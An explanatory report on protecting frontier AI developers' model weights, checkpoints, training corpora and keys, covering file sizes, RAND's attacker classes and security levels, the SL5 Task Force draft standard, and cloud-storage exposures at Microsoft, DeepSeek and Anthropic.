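# Protecting the stored training data and model weights of frontier AI developers

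## What is stored, where, and what an attacker wants with it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend months training large AI models on huge collections of text, images and code. The result is a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights, stored in a set of files. Anyone who copies these files and has enough computer chips can run the model without the developer's permission. Protecting a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) therefore largely means protecting stored data: the weights, the snapshots saved during training, the training data, and the cryptographic keys that unlock them all.

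Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the American research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed around thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry about how to stop the theft of weights. RAND sorted the defences into five security levels, which the next section explains.

### The files and their sizes

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of multiplication and addition that use numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs. Each weight is one parameter, and the size of the file that stores the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter.

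The weights of a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes (TB) at one byte per parameter, which fits on a single drive from an electronics shop, or 4 TB at two bytes (16 bits). That parameter count is realistic, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights for download), has 2.8 trillion. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives that model's file size as about 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter and about 1.4 TB at 4 bits, so rounding alone shrinks the file by a factor of four.

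A checkpoint, the saved state of a model during training, is much bigger, because resuming a training run takes more than the weights. The extra data belong to the optimiser, the procedure that works out how far to move each weight at each step. The usual choice is a method called Adam. For every weight it takes the gradient *g*, which measures how the model's error changes as that weight changes, and updates two running averages:

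*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

Adam then moves the weight against the gradient by an amount proportional to *m*/√*v*, with a small correction in the early steps. The constants β₁ and β₂, both a little below 1, set how much old gradients count. A weight moves much faster when its gradients keep pointing the same way than when they fluctuate. The software must store *m* and *v* for every weight between steps. It also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because many of the steps are too small to change a 16-bit number.

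Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, a design for faster checkpointing, add this up to 14 bytes per parameter. For the hypothetical model the sum looks like this:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size at 2 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 4 TB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 8 TB |
| Running average of gradients (*m*) | 4 | 8 TB |
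| Running average of squared gradients (*v*) | 4 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 28 TB |

Real systems vary a little. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes training software that leaves the 16-bit copy out of the checkpoint and rebuilds it on loading. Its checkpoint for a model of 166.7 billion parameters takes up 1,863 GiB, almost exactly 12 bytes per parameter. The same layout would reduce the hypothetical model's checkpoint to 24 TB.

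A 28 TB checkpoint includes the model's weights, so stealing the model from it is not fourteen times as hard as stealing the 2 TB of weights on their own. A thief can take only the master copy, which is usually split across many files, one for each chip in the run, and round it to one byte per parameter. The optimiser's two averages matter mainly to someone who wants to continue the original run, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns of spikes and noisy updates when a run resumes without them. But people fine-tune open-weight models every day from published weights, with no optimiser state. Developers save many checkpoints, and those from late in a run need about as much protection as the finished model.

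The training corpus is the stored text, images, code and human feedback on which a developer trains the model. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Four tokens make about three words, according to RAND. An English word and the space after it take up five or six bytes, so a token averages about four bytes. An illustrative corpus of 15 trillion text tokens would therefore take up about 60 TB. RAND mentions a rumoured figure of more than 10 TB for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

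Developers also store the keys to their encrypted files. A 256-bit key, the strength that RAND asks for from its second security level up, is 32 bytes long. Cloud systems usually use two layers of keys. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes this arrangement for models that customers have adapted on Amazon's cloud. A data key encrypts the model, and a second key, which stays inside a key management service, encrypts the data key. Software that needs the model sends the service a request to decrypt the data key. This is safer than leaving keys in files, but an attacker who takes over that software's permissions can make the same request without seeing the key in the service.

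### How the copies multiply

Developers gather raw training data by crawling the web, buying from vendors and paying people to write or rate answers. They then remove duplicates, junk and whatever else they have decided to leave out. Engineers like to rerun a late stage without repeating the early ones, so a corpus tends to exist in several versions (raw, filtered, split into tokens) before training starts. Much of it sits in object storage, a type of cloud storage that keeps files in named containers and lets programs reach them over the network under access rules.

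Developers copy the training state on the cluster because hardware fails. Han and colleagues cite Meta's experience with Llama 3, where 54 days of training brought 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. At eight or nine interruptions a day, developers have to save often. Han and colleagues' own system keeps recent changes in the memory of both the machine that made them and a neighbouring machine, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage such as Amazon's S3, so the training state is spread over three places by design.

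Researchers then want to use the model for experiments. RAND's second security level allows for "multiple untracked copies" of the weights on the internal network, because a researcher may, for example, copy them to a separate server. At this level, the organisation should either prevent copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on the highest security level, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, a practice she expected labs to scale back.

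The weights spread most when the model goes on sale. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), the parameters change constantly during training and stay within a few tightly managed clusters, whereas the finished weights go to rented chips in other companies' data centres and stay loaded for as long as the service runs. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock has a separate deployment account for each model maker in each Region (a geographic group of data centres), and AWS places a "deep copy" of the maker's software in those accounts. The maker has no access to the accounts, so it has to trust AWS to guard the copies. Customers can spread the weights further by copying some customised models from one Region to another (AWS, *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region*,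 2026).

One developer may deal with many such landlords, and any site that serves a model needs the weights on site. The financial newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced Anthropic's computing contracts through other companies' filings and announcements. It found capacity in two SpaceX data-centre clusters, a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, leased Google chips, and a Kentucky campus due in 2027 and 2028.

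Each site also holds many copies of the model. Suppose that each chip has 200 GB of memory and the operator gives sixteen chips to every running copy of the 2 TB model, to leave room for work in progress. A fleet of 100,000 chips then holds 6,250 identical copies in memory, any one of which is enough for a thief.

### What an attacker wants

Security engineers separate three harms, and they call for different defences.

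Loss of secrecy is the one that people usually mean by theft. A competitor could sell the model without having paid for the training. A state could put it to work on hacking or weapons research. Thiergart stresses that a thief can also strip out the safety training that the developer added before release. Running costs are no great obstacle: RAND put them, in 2024, at under half a cent per thousand tokens. And the loss is permanent. The developer still has its own files, so nothing looks missing, and it has no way to call the copy back. By 2024 RAND already counted one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two. (A rival can also train its own model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. That copies abilities without touching the stored files.)

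Loss of integrity means that someone alters the files, for example by slipping documents into the corpus or editing a checkpoint. The attacker needs permission to write to the files, not just to read them as a thief would, but may need to move very little data, so the size of the files is no protection. Thiergart argues for taking this threat seriously because a rival country that has caught up gains little from stealing a model but may gain a great deal from slowing the other side down. Subtle damage that only gradually hurts performance could also go unnoticed for a long time. A later section explains how such tampering works.

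Loss of availability means the developer cannot access its own files because an attacker has deleted them or encrypted them for ransom. According to Anthropic's share prospectus, as quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), frontier training takes weeks or months and costs many millions of dollars. A developer that loses its latest checkpoint loses the training done since the previous one, or the whole run if no checkpoint survives.

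More backups are the obvious remedy for that last harm, but each one is another copy to steal, so developers cannot maximise both availability and secrecy. Open-weight models are an extreme case of availability without secrecy. Moonshot AI's published weights are no longer secret, and thousands of downloads would make an excellent backup, but its users still need to know that the file they downloaded is the one Moonshot AI made.

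### At rest, in transit and in use

How a file is exposed depends on what is happening to it. Data at rest are stored on a disk or in object storage, while data in transit are moving over a network, for instance from the training cluster to a serving site. Encryption protects both well if the keys are safe, and RAND asks for it even at its lowest security level.

Data in use are harder to protect because the weights must be decrypted before a chip can compute with them. Jain and colleagues point out that in ordinary serving, the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's memory from the moment the service starts. Confidential computing is meant to protect them there, using hardware that shuts out even the machine's operator. RAND requires it from its fourth security level up, and a later section explains how well it works.

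This affects training data and model weights unequally. Training data is at rest most of the time, and a developer can restrict access to it once training is over, but the weights of a popular model are in use day and night in data centers owned by other companies.

### Why RAND put the weights first

RAND studied only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It left out training data, source code and architecture (how a model's layers fit together), as well as integrity and availability, though it called all of them important.

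RAND's main argument is that someone who steals the weights gets the result of the developer's whole investment. To reproduce them, a rival needs the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run stolen weights, the rival needs only chips and the architecture, which it might be able to infer from the weights themselves. A rival that steals only the training data still has to pay for the algorithmic improvements and the computing power.

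RAND also argued that weights are easier to protect than architectures or training data. An architecture is a small amount of information that many engineers have to know, and any of them can leave with it memorized. Weights run to terabytes, and few people need to read them in full, since most work with a model can go through an interface that doesn't expose the file. That makes it practical to restrict access to the weights and to notice when a large amount of data starts to leave. Training data often come from the public web or commercial vendors, so the developer never had exclusive control of them.

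The argument about gain holds up well, but the argument about data is now weaker because it fits a web crawl much better than the data developers now add afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. Much of the data for that stage is made to order or in-house, so a rival cannot simply download it. Thiergart makes a related complaint that algorithmic secrets, which can be a few lines of code, are much harder to guard than weights and have had less attention. RAND's ranking is a good guide to where a defender can get results, but it is less useful for identifying what else would be worth stealing.

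### What is secret in a training corpus

Anyone can crawl the public web, so the theft of that part of a corpus exposes little that was secret. Licensed material, such as books, news archives and specialist databases, is also available for others to buy. A thief gets it without paying, and the developer's main problem is that it has breached its contracts with publishers. A crawl also collects personal data such as names and addresses, and some developers train on their users' conversations. A leak of this data would be serious even if no competitor learned anything from it, because it would harm the people in the files.

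Human feedback is closer to a trade secret. It consists of example answers written by people and people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Some of these people are doctors, lawyers or programmers paid at professional rates. A million comparisons of 2,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, take up 8 GB, which fits on a USB stick and would not trigger an alarm set to detect terabytes leaving the network.

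Stealing synthetic data, which is text that a model has generated for training other models, lets a thief distill that model without querying it. Normally a rival has to send the stronger model many queries, and the developer can spot the pattern and close the account. A stored set of synthetic data already contains the model's answers, and the model may be one that the developer has never released.

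The smallest part, the recipe for the corpus, may also be the most valuable. It fits in a short configuration file and specifies which sources to include, in what proportions, how strictly to filter them, how often to repeat the good ones and in what order to present them. Developers run many costly experiments to make these choices. With the recipe, a rival could rebuild much of the public part of the corpus without stealing any of the 60 TB.

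## Security levels and the attackers they are meant to stop

The measures that stop a hobbyist do little against an intelligence agency that can get its own agent hired. RAND therefore sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system needs to stop operations of the matching class.

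### Five classes of attacker

RAND gave each class a rough size: how many people work on one operation, for how long and with how much money.

| Class | Team and time | Budget | Examples | What the matching level should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | SL1: likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Lone professionals, skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: likely stop most professional opportunistic efforts |
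| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stop syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-backed groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stop most standard operations by such institutions |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: plausibly stop most of these operations |

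The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can. States also have advantages beyond their budgets. An OC4 team has legal cover and can intercept communications. An OC5 team has expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and access that its state has built up over decades. RAND adds that a state with a stock of hacking tools pays far less to reuse one than an outsider would pay to develop it, so an attack's estimated price can overstate its difficulty.

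The class describes the operation rather than the group behind it. When a skilled gang sends out untargeted attacks, those attacks count as OC2. RAND estimates that the top countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Whether a lab faces an OC5 operation thus depends on how badly some state wants its weights, which the lab cannot easily find out.

Insiders (people with some legitimate access to an organisation's systems) are hard to place in this scheme. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but may already be able to open the files the syndicate is trying to reach. RAND put both in OC3 because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, but acknowledged that the measures only partly overlap.

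### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND drew on interviews with 32 people to work out what each class of attacker could do. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND compiled 38 attack routes from the interviews and the literature. It listed a route if it found a documented case, if several experts vouched for non-public cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely.

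The attack routes fall into nine categories. Four are digital: running unauthorised code, misusing existing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing the main defences, for instance through a wrong setting or a forgotten copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and attacks on isolated networks; physical intrusion; supply chain attacks; and human intelligence, which means recruiting, threatening or planting people.

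RAND and its experts then scored every route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The score stands for the chance that a single operation succeeds by that route. A 1 means a chance of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80%. Here are six of the routes:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
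| Finding an extra, less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Software flaws in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Deliberate backdoors in access control products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection. Where a route attacks a particular defence, such as tamper-proof hardware, they assumed that the company had that defence too. The chance accounts for whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to bear the cost and risk.

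These scores rate an attack's chance of bringing the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so they should not be read as probabilities of theft. A thief who needs three independent steps, each with an 80% chance, completes all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A route with a 10% chance gets RAND's lowest score, but ten such attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success.

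RAND also used the scores to decide roughly where each defence belongs. It placed the measures against each attack route in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that route. Bribery scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so defences against bribed staff begin at SL3. RAND then revised the lists of measures over several rounds of consultation, partly to add redundancy, so they don't follow strictly from the scores. It found eight routes that were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, though a summary figure in the report gives the number as about a dozen. One of these routes is getting an agent hired, and a company that has worried only about criminals may have no defence against it.

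The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about the weaker attackers. Their views on physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence varied widely. They were especially divided over side-channel attacks, which read secrets from signals such as a device's timing or radio emissions, and over ready access to a large stock of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Most agreed that there was large uncertainty about attacks specific to AI. Across all routes, they disagreed far more about OC4 and OC5 than about OC1 to OC3.

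RAND's published scores can hide disagreement among its experts. RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion, so a 3 might mean that everyone said 3 or that they split between 1 and 5. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when documented cases existed, but it could not use documents to refute experts who overrated a secret capability. However, many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so a list based only on public cases would understate the threat. The scores for OC1 to OC3 deserve much more trust than those for OC4 and OC5.

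### What each level adds for stored weights

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 is decent ordinary practice. The developer keeps the weights mainly with a standard cloud provider, encrypts them as best it can, limits access to the relevant groups of employees and logs who opens the files. Its security team may be one person.

At SL2 the developer keeps weights only on servers and holds all encryption keys in a central management system. Guards control the data centre and log visitors. Staff who work with the weights must use a physical security key as well as a password, and the system records what they do in a log that nobody can edit. An outside firm tests the defences by attacking them. But SL2 isn't meant to stop an employee who abuses legitimate access, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at this level.

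SL3 removes direct access to the files, even for authorised researchers. They work through one of three restricted interfaces:

- Reviewed functions that security staff consider hard to abuse, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer.
- A server that runs any code a researcher uploads but lets out very little data, for example less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.
- An isolated room where researchers can do as they like with the weights, but which no storage device may enter or leave.

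RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to use the output-limited server, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. Each full copy would also need approval from several people, including a senior executive. These rules would disrupt daily work. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights, so they would not work with any of the three interfaces.

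SL3 also includes a programme against insider threats. The developer checks the background of every employee, screens those with access to the weights or sensitive systems every six months, and trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. The security team grows to two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger.

The last big addition at SL3 is a second independent layer of security. RAND requires each layer to hold even if an attacker has completely defeated all the others, and testers count the failure of one layer as a failure of the whole system. If an attacker has a 10% chance of beating each of two independent layers, the chance of beating both is 1%. But if one administrator can switch off both layers, bribing that administrator defeats both. RAND asks for four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each additional layer is harder to find because it must share no staff, supplier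 or software with the rest.

SL4 assumes an attacker with many zero-days, so the developer can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The weights stay inside a protected setup, either a single machine or a whole data centre, that is physically separate from everything else. Hardware, such as a deliberately slow cable, limits how much data can leave. RAND's example limit is 5% of the size of the weights per year across all connections. For the 2 TB model of the previous section, that is 100 GB a year, or about 3 kilobytes per second. At four bytes per token, the setup could send out roughly 800 tokens of text per second, far too few to serve a data centre's customers. RAND says the right figure needs more research. Its experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others called them ineffective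 and harmful to legitimate work.

SL4 requires confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area. That area runs only audited code that cannot output the weights or their key. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next strategic step, although RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production in mid-2024. At SL4, any change to the code that handles the weights must also wait at least 24 hours so that several people can see it and block it. The security team has about 100 members and can veto product decisions. RAND suspected that no standard cloud service could meet these storage rules.

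For SL5, RAND's appendix offers two storage designs. In one, the weights sit on a completely isolated network. Several people must approve anything that leaves it, and no more than 50 GB a month may leave by any means. The other design would hold an entire model in a sealed device modeled on the hardware security module, which uses a secret key without revealing it. The device could run and fine-tune the model, but its hardware would have no way to output the weights. RAND considered this design far more robust and expected developers to serve the public from such devices, though it knew of no existing example.

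The rest of the SL5 list resembles the rules for a top-secret government site. Armed guards protect the area, and nobody works on the system alone. Inspectors check the hardware as often as weekly for drill holes and swapped cables. If staff lose a key, the data it protects cannot be recovered. Engineers formally verify (prove mathematically) that the most critical hardware behaves as designed. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get personal protection, since a state may threaten them. In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

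### The SL5 Standard

Two years later, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) of the SL5 Task Force published a draft standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It sets out 43 controls in ten families and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The task force is a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, and its 100-person technical group consists mostly of security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The standard's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though being named there doesn't imply endorsement. According to the task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on their default path will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

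The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many entries in the catalogue contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills them in for a particular purpose. For example, one entry requires two people to authorise certain actions, which the organisation specifies. For SL5 these include operations on the weights, and one of the two people must hold the task force's highest personnel rating. The task force wrote this overlay itself, and NIST is writing separate overlays for AI. In its draft for predictive systems, NIST (2026) assumes that a breach would have only a moderate impact.

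The draft lists only 43 controls for SL5 because it covers only what an organisation must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards. Later versions are meant to build on Impact Level 6, which the *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the Pentagon's standard for cloud companies that handle secret information. The task force wants labs to be able to have SL5 in place within six months of deciding to adopt it. A lab that started on the building only after that decision would miss the target by years.

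The design has one isolated network inside another. The outer network, which may link several sites, has no connection to the internet. It contains "weight enclaves", each confined to a single facility, which hold the protected models and run only approved, signed code. Hardware limits how much data can flow out of an enclave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. Two devices from different suppliers encrypt traffic between sites in series, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose it. The enclaves' racks have shielding that reduces radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

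The task force's draft differs from RAND's SL5 in scope and expected use. RAND's levels deal with the theft of weights, whereas the task force also wants to protect research, software, inputs and outputs, and to guard against sabotage and loss of access. (RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later gave research ideas their own five-level scale.) The task force has in mind a lab whose AI does most of its research internally, so the lab's network contains nothing that the public can reach. A lab could comply with the draft and still have no approved way to sell access to the protected model, which RAND's sealed devices were meant to allow.

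The draft leaves large questions open, including the limit on data leaving an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data, or whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state. If the links can't, training one model across several sites may become impractical. Commercial AI chips also fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and commercial threat models leave out physical attacks.

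### A list of measures or an outcome

RAND uses "SL3" for both a security outcome and a benchmark. A system meets the definition of SL3 if it can likely stop syndicates and insiders (OC3). The SL3 benchmark lists the measures that RAND's experts thought a system would need, at a minimum, to meet that definition. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer can therefore implement every listed measure and still be breached by an OC3 attack, or reach the outcome by other means.

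Nobody has measured how closely the lists match the outcomes. The feasibility scores don't measure this, because they describe attacks on a company at SL1, and RAND published no corresponding scores for a company that has adopted the SL3 or SL4 list. The claim that the SL4 benchmark stops most standard state operations rests on expert judgement, and the experts disagree most on this point. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

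The numbers in the lists are also rougher than they look. SL5's monthly allowance of 50 GB comes to 600 GB a year, or 30% of the hypothetical 2 TB model, while SL4's example limit would let out only 100 GB. This isn't necessarily a security gap, since SL5 inherits SL4's limit on network connections and people must review each export. But a developer who copied the 50 GB figure without knowing its purpose might set a weaker limit than SL4's.

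The lists of security measures also go out of date faster than the definitions of the levels. RAND measured attackers by human labour, and AI reduces the labour an attack needs. If one person with a team of AI agents can do the work of ten professionals, that person's operation belongs in OC3, whatever it cost. The definition of SL3 would still hold, but more people could mount the attacks it has to stop, and some of the measures chosen in 2024 might no longer be enough.

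Lists of security measures are still needed because an outsider can check whether a developer holds its keys in a key management system, but cannot observe whether its security is "likely to stop OC3". RAND wrote the levels partly for the labs' own safety policies, which often named the attackers to be stopped without concrete plans for stopping them. In a separate study of regulation in sectors such as nuclear power and health care, RAND found that compliance depends on leadership and institutional capacity, verification and enforcement, as well as security requirements. The benchmarks supply only the requirements. Under the SL5 draft, a lab's own security chief would certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification among their open questions.

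### One number for many routes

Suppose a lab has excellent defences against outside hackers and none against a bribed employee. RAND's definitions don't allow separate ratings for the two threats. If the rest of its security is sound, the lab is at SL2, since neither SL1 nor SL2 covers insiders. To reach SL3, it would also need defences against insiders.

A model's security level is set by its weakest defence. RAND stresses that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another, because each can be a separate path to the weights. The same applies to copies of the model. If a developer guards its main data centre to SL4 but rents a serving site that only meets SL2, a thief will target the rented site, so the model is only protected to SL2. Saying "the lab is at SL3" is therefore imprecise, because the claim should cover a particular model and every place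 that holds it.

The minimum is the right number for deciding whether a model is safe from a given class of attacker. But it is a poor guide to what to fix, since a lab with one gap can have the same rating as a lab with fifty. It also hides progress, because the lab in the example could become much harder to hack and still remain at SL2 until it addressed the risk from its own staff. A separate rating for each of the nine categories would be more useful for choosing fixes and tracking progress.

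### What "plausibly" promises

RAND says systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, while a system at SL5, the top level, "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". The SL5 wording describes how good the argument for the system is and doesn't state a success rate.

One reason for the caution is that labs cannot realistically test the higher security levels. To test an SL3 system with an attack of about the right size, a lab can hire ten excellent hackers for a few months and give them employee credentials and the source code. At SL4, a lab might afford the $10 million, but its testers would lack legal cover and the power to intercept communications. At SL5, no lab can hire 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of the public state of the art to spend years attacking its system. A lack of detected breaches is also weak evidence of security, since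 RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them.

A system that stops "most" operations can still fail against repeated attempts, because a thief needs to succeed only once. If it stops 90% of operations and a state makes ten independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Repetition matters more at SL4 than at SL5, because a leading state can run hundreds of OC4 operations but has to choose its few top-priority targets carefully.

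## Cloud storage left open by mistake

RAND's five classes describe how much effort an attack takes. A wrong storage setting can reduce that effort so much that a stranger with a web browser can download files that would otherwise take a team of professionals to steal.

Security engineers call this a misconfiguration, meaning a setting that grants access nobody meant to grant. Because the system is working as configured, outsiders don't have to steal a password, exploit a software flaw or otherwise get past a working defence. Nor do they need an insider with legitimate access to leak the files. The storage service treats visitors to an open container as authorised, so their access does not in itself trigger an alarm.

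A mistake can also lead to a break-in. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, traced an attack to an access key that its supplier Fireworks AI had exposed (*An update on our recent security incident*, November 2026). According to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), the key opened a container of old coding sessions. Some of the session files contained more credentials, which the attackers used to enter other systems.

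### How a storage service decides who gets in

Administrators of object storage write two main kinds of rule. An identity rule belongs to a person or program and lists what they may do ("this training job may read these containers"). A container rule belongs to the container and lists who may use it. On Amazon's cloud, when the requester and the container belong to the same account, the decision comes down to this:

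access = (identity rule allows OR container rule allows) AND no rule forbids

A request is denied if no rule mentions it, so a new container starts out private. But any one rule can grant access, so a single careless grant opens the container however strict the other grants are. Most of the remedies rely on prohibitions, because one prohibition overrides any number of grants.

A container rule can also grant access to everyone, including people without an account. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has a public setting for each container that does the same. Companies use public containers for website images and free downloads, but any private files put in one are exposed too. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) describes an exposed container at 302.ai, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The container held 17.6 million files, including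 more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, though nobody has confirmed that a malicious visitor took any.

Signed links are harder to keep track of. A signed link is a web address that carries its own permission, so whoever has the address has the access. Azure calls the permission part a SAS token (short for shared access signature). The person creating it chooses which files it covers, what the holder may do with them and when it expires, and software then computes a signature:

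signature = HMAC-SHA256(account key, files + operations + expiry date)

HMAC-SHA256 turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short fingerprint that nobody can produce without the key. When somebody opens the link, Azure recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the one in the link. If somebody has edited the expiry date, the fingerprints won't match, so people can't extend their own access.

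The weakness is that Azure doesn't need a list of links to do this check. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that the most popular type of token is computed on the user's own machine and leaves no record in Azure. An administrator can't see that the link exists, and the storage account still looks private. To cancel one link, the administrator has to replace the account key, which also cancels every other link signed with it.

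The remaining failures don't involve storage rules. A database without a password accepts commands from anyone who can reach it. If an engineer commits a key to public code, strangers can use it to act with the engineer's permissions. Deleting the key from the code later doesn't help much, because GitHub, the main site for sharing code, keeps the older versions. A forgotten copy, such as a backup of a researcher's workstation, has only the protection of its new location.

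### Three exposures at AI developers

In July 2020 Microsoft's AI researchers published some image-recognition models on GitHub, with a signed link for downloading them. Wiz came across the link in June 2023 while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage, and found that it opened the whole storage account. Besides the models, the account held 38 TB of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

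The link also gave full control, so a visitor could have deleted or replaced files, including the public models. Those models used a file format that can carry code that runs on the computer of anyone who loads them (a later section covers tampering).

The original link was due to expire on 5 October 2021. The next day somebody issued a new one, valid until 6 October 2051. The private files were open for between twenty months and almost three years, depending on whether the 2020 link was equally broad, which Wiz's timeline doesn't record. Microsoft (2023) cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it. It acknowledged that its own scanner had already found the link, but that the finding was wrongly dismissed as a false alarm.

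Neither company reported any secret weights or unpublished training data in the account, but neither itemised the 38 TB of private data. Microsoft described the exposed material as information belonging to two former employees and found no customer data in it. The private data was larger than the 28 TB checkpoint in the earlier example.

In January 2025, Wiz researchers discovered that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had mistakenly left a database open to the internet. They first listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses, most of which looked harmless, then tried network ports (numbered entrances to a server) other than the two that websites normally use. Within minutes they found the database, which required no password and had a web page where anyone could run commands. They listed its tables and found one with over a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, secret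 keys and details of internal systems.

Visitors had full control of this database too, and depending on its settings they might have been able to read other files on the server. For ethical reasons, Wiz only listed what was there, so its report doesn't show how much further an attacker could have gone. It is also unclear how long the database was open. The logs went back to 6 January, and Wiz announced its finding on the last Wednesday of that month (Fortune, 2025), but the database could have been open before the oldest surviving entry, or only for the final days. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz got in touch. Wiz didn't report finding any weights or training corpus, and DeepSeek had just published the weights of R1, its best-known model, anyway. However, some developers train on chat logs.

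Anthropic's exposure in March 2026 came from the system behind its website. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that every file staff uploaded to it was public unless somebody marked it private. Anyone who knew how to send the right request could retrieve unpublished files without logging in. According to Quartz, Nolan, a reporter at *Fortune*, identified the files herself and had two outside security researchers assess them. One of the researchers, Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, counted close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published on its news or research pages. They included plans for a retreat for chief executives and a draft announcement of Mythos, which the draft called the most capable model Anthropic had trained.

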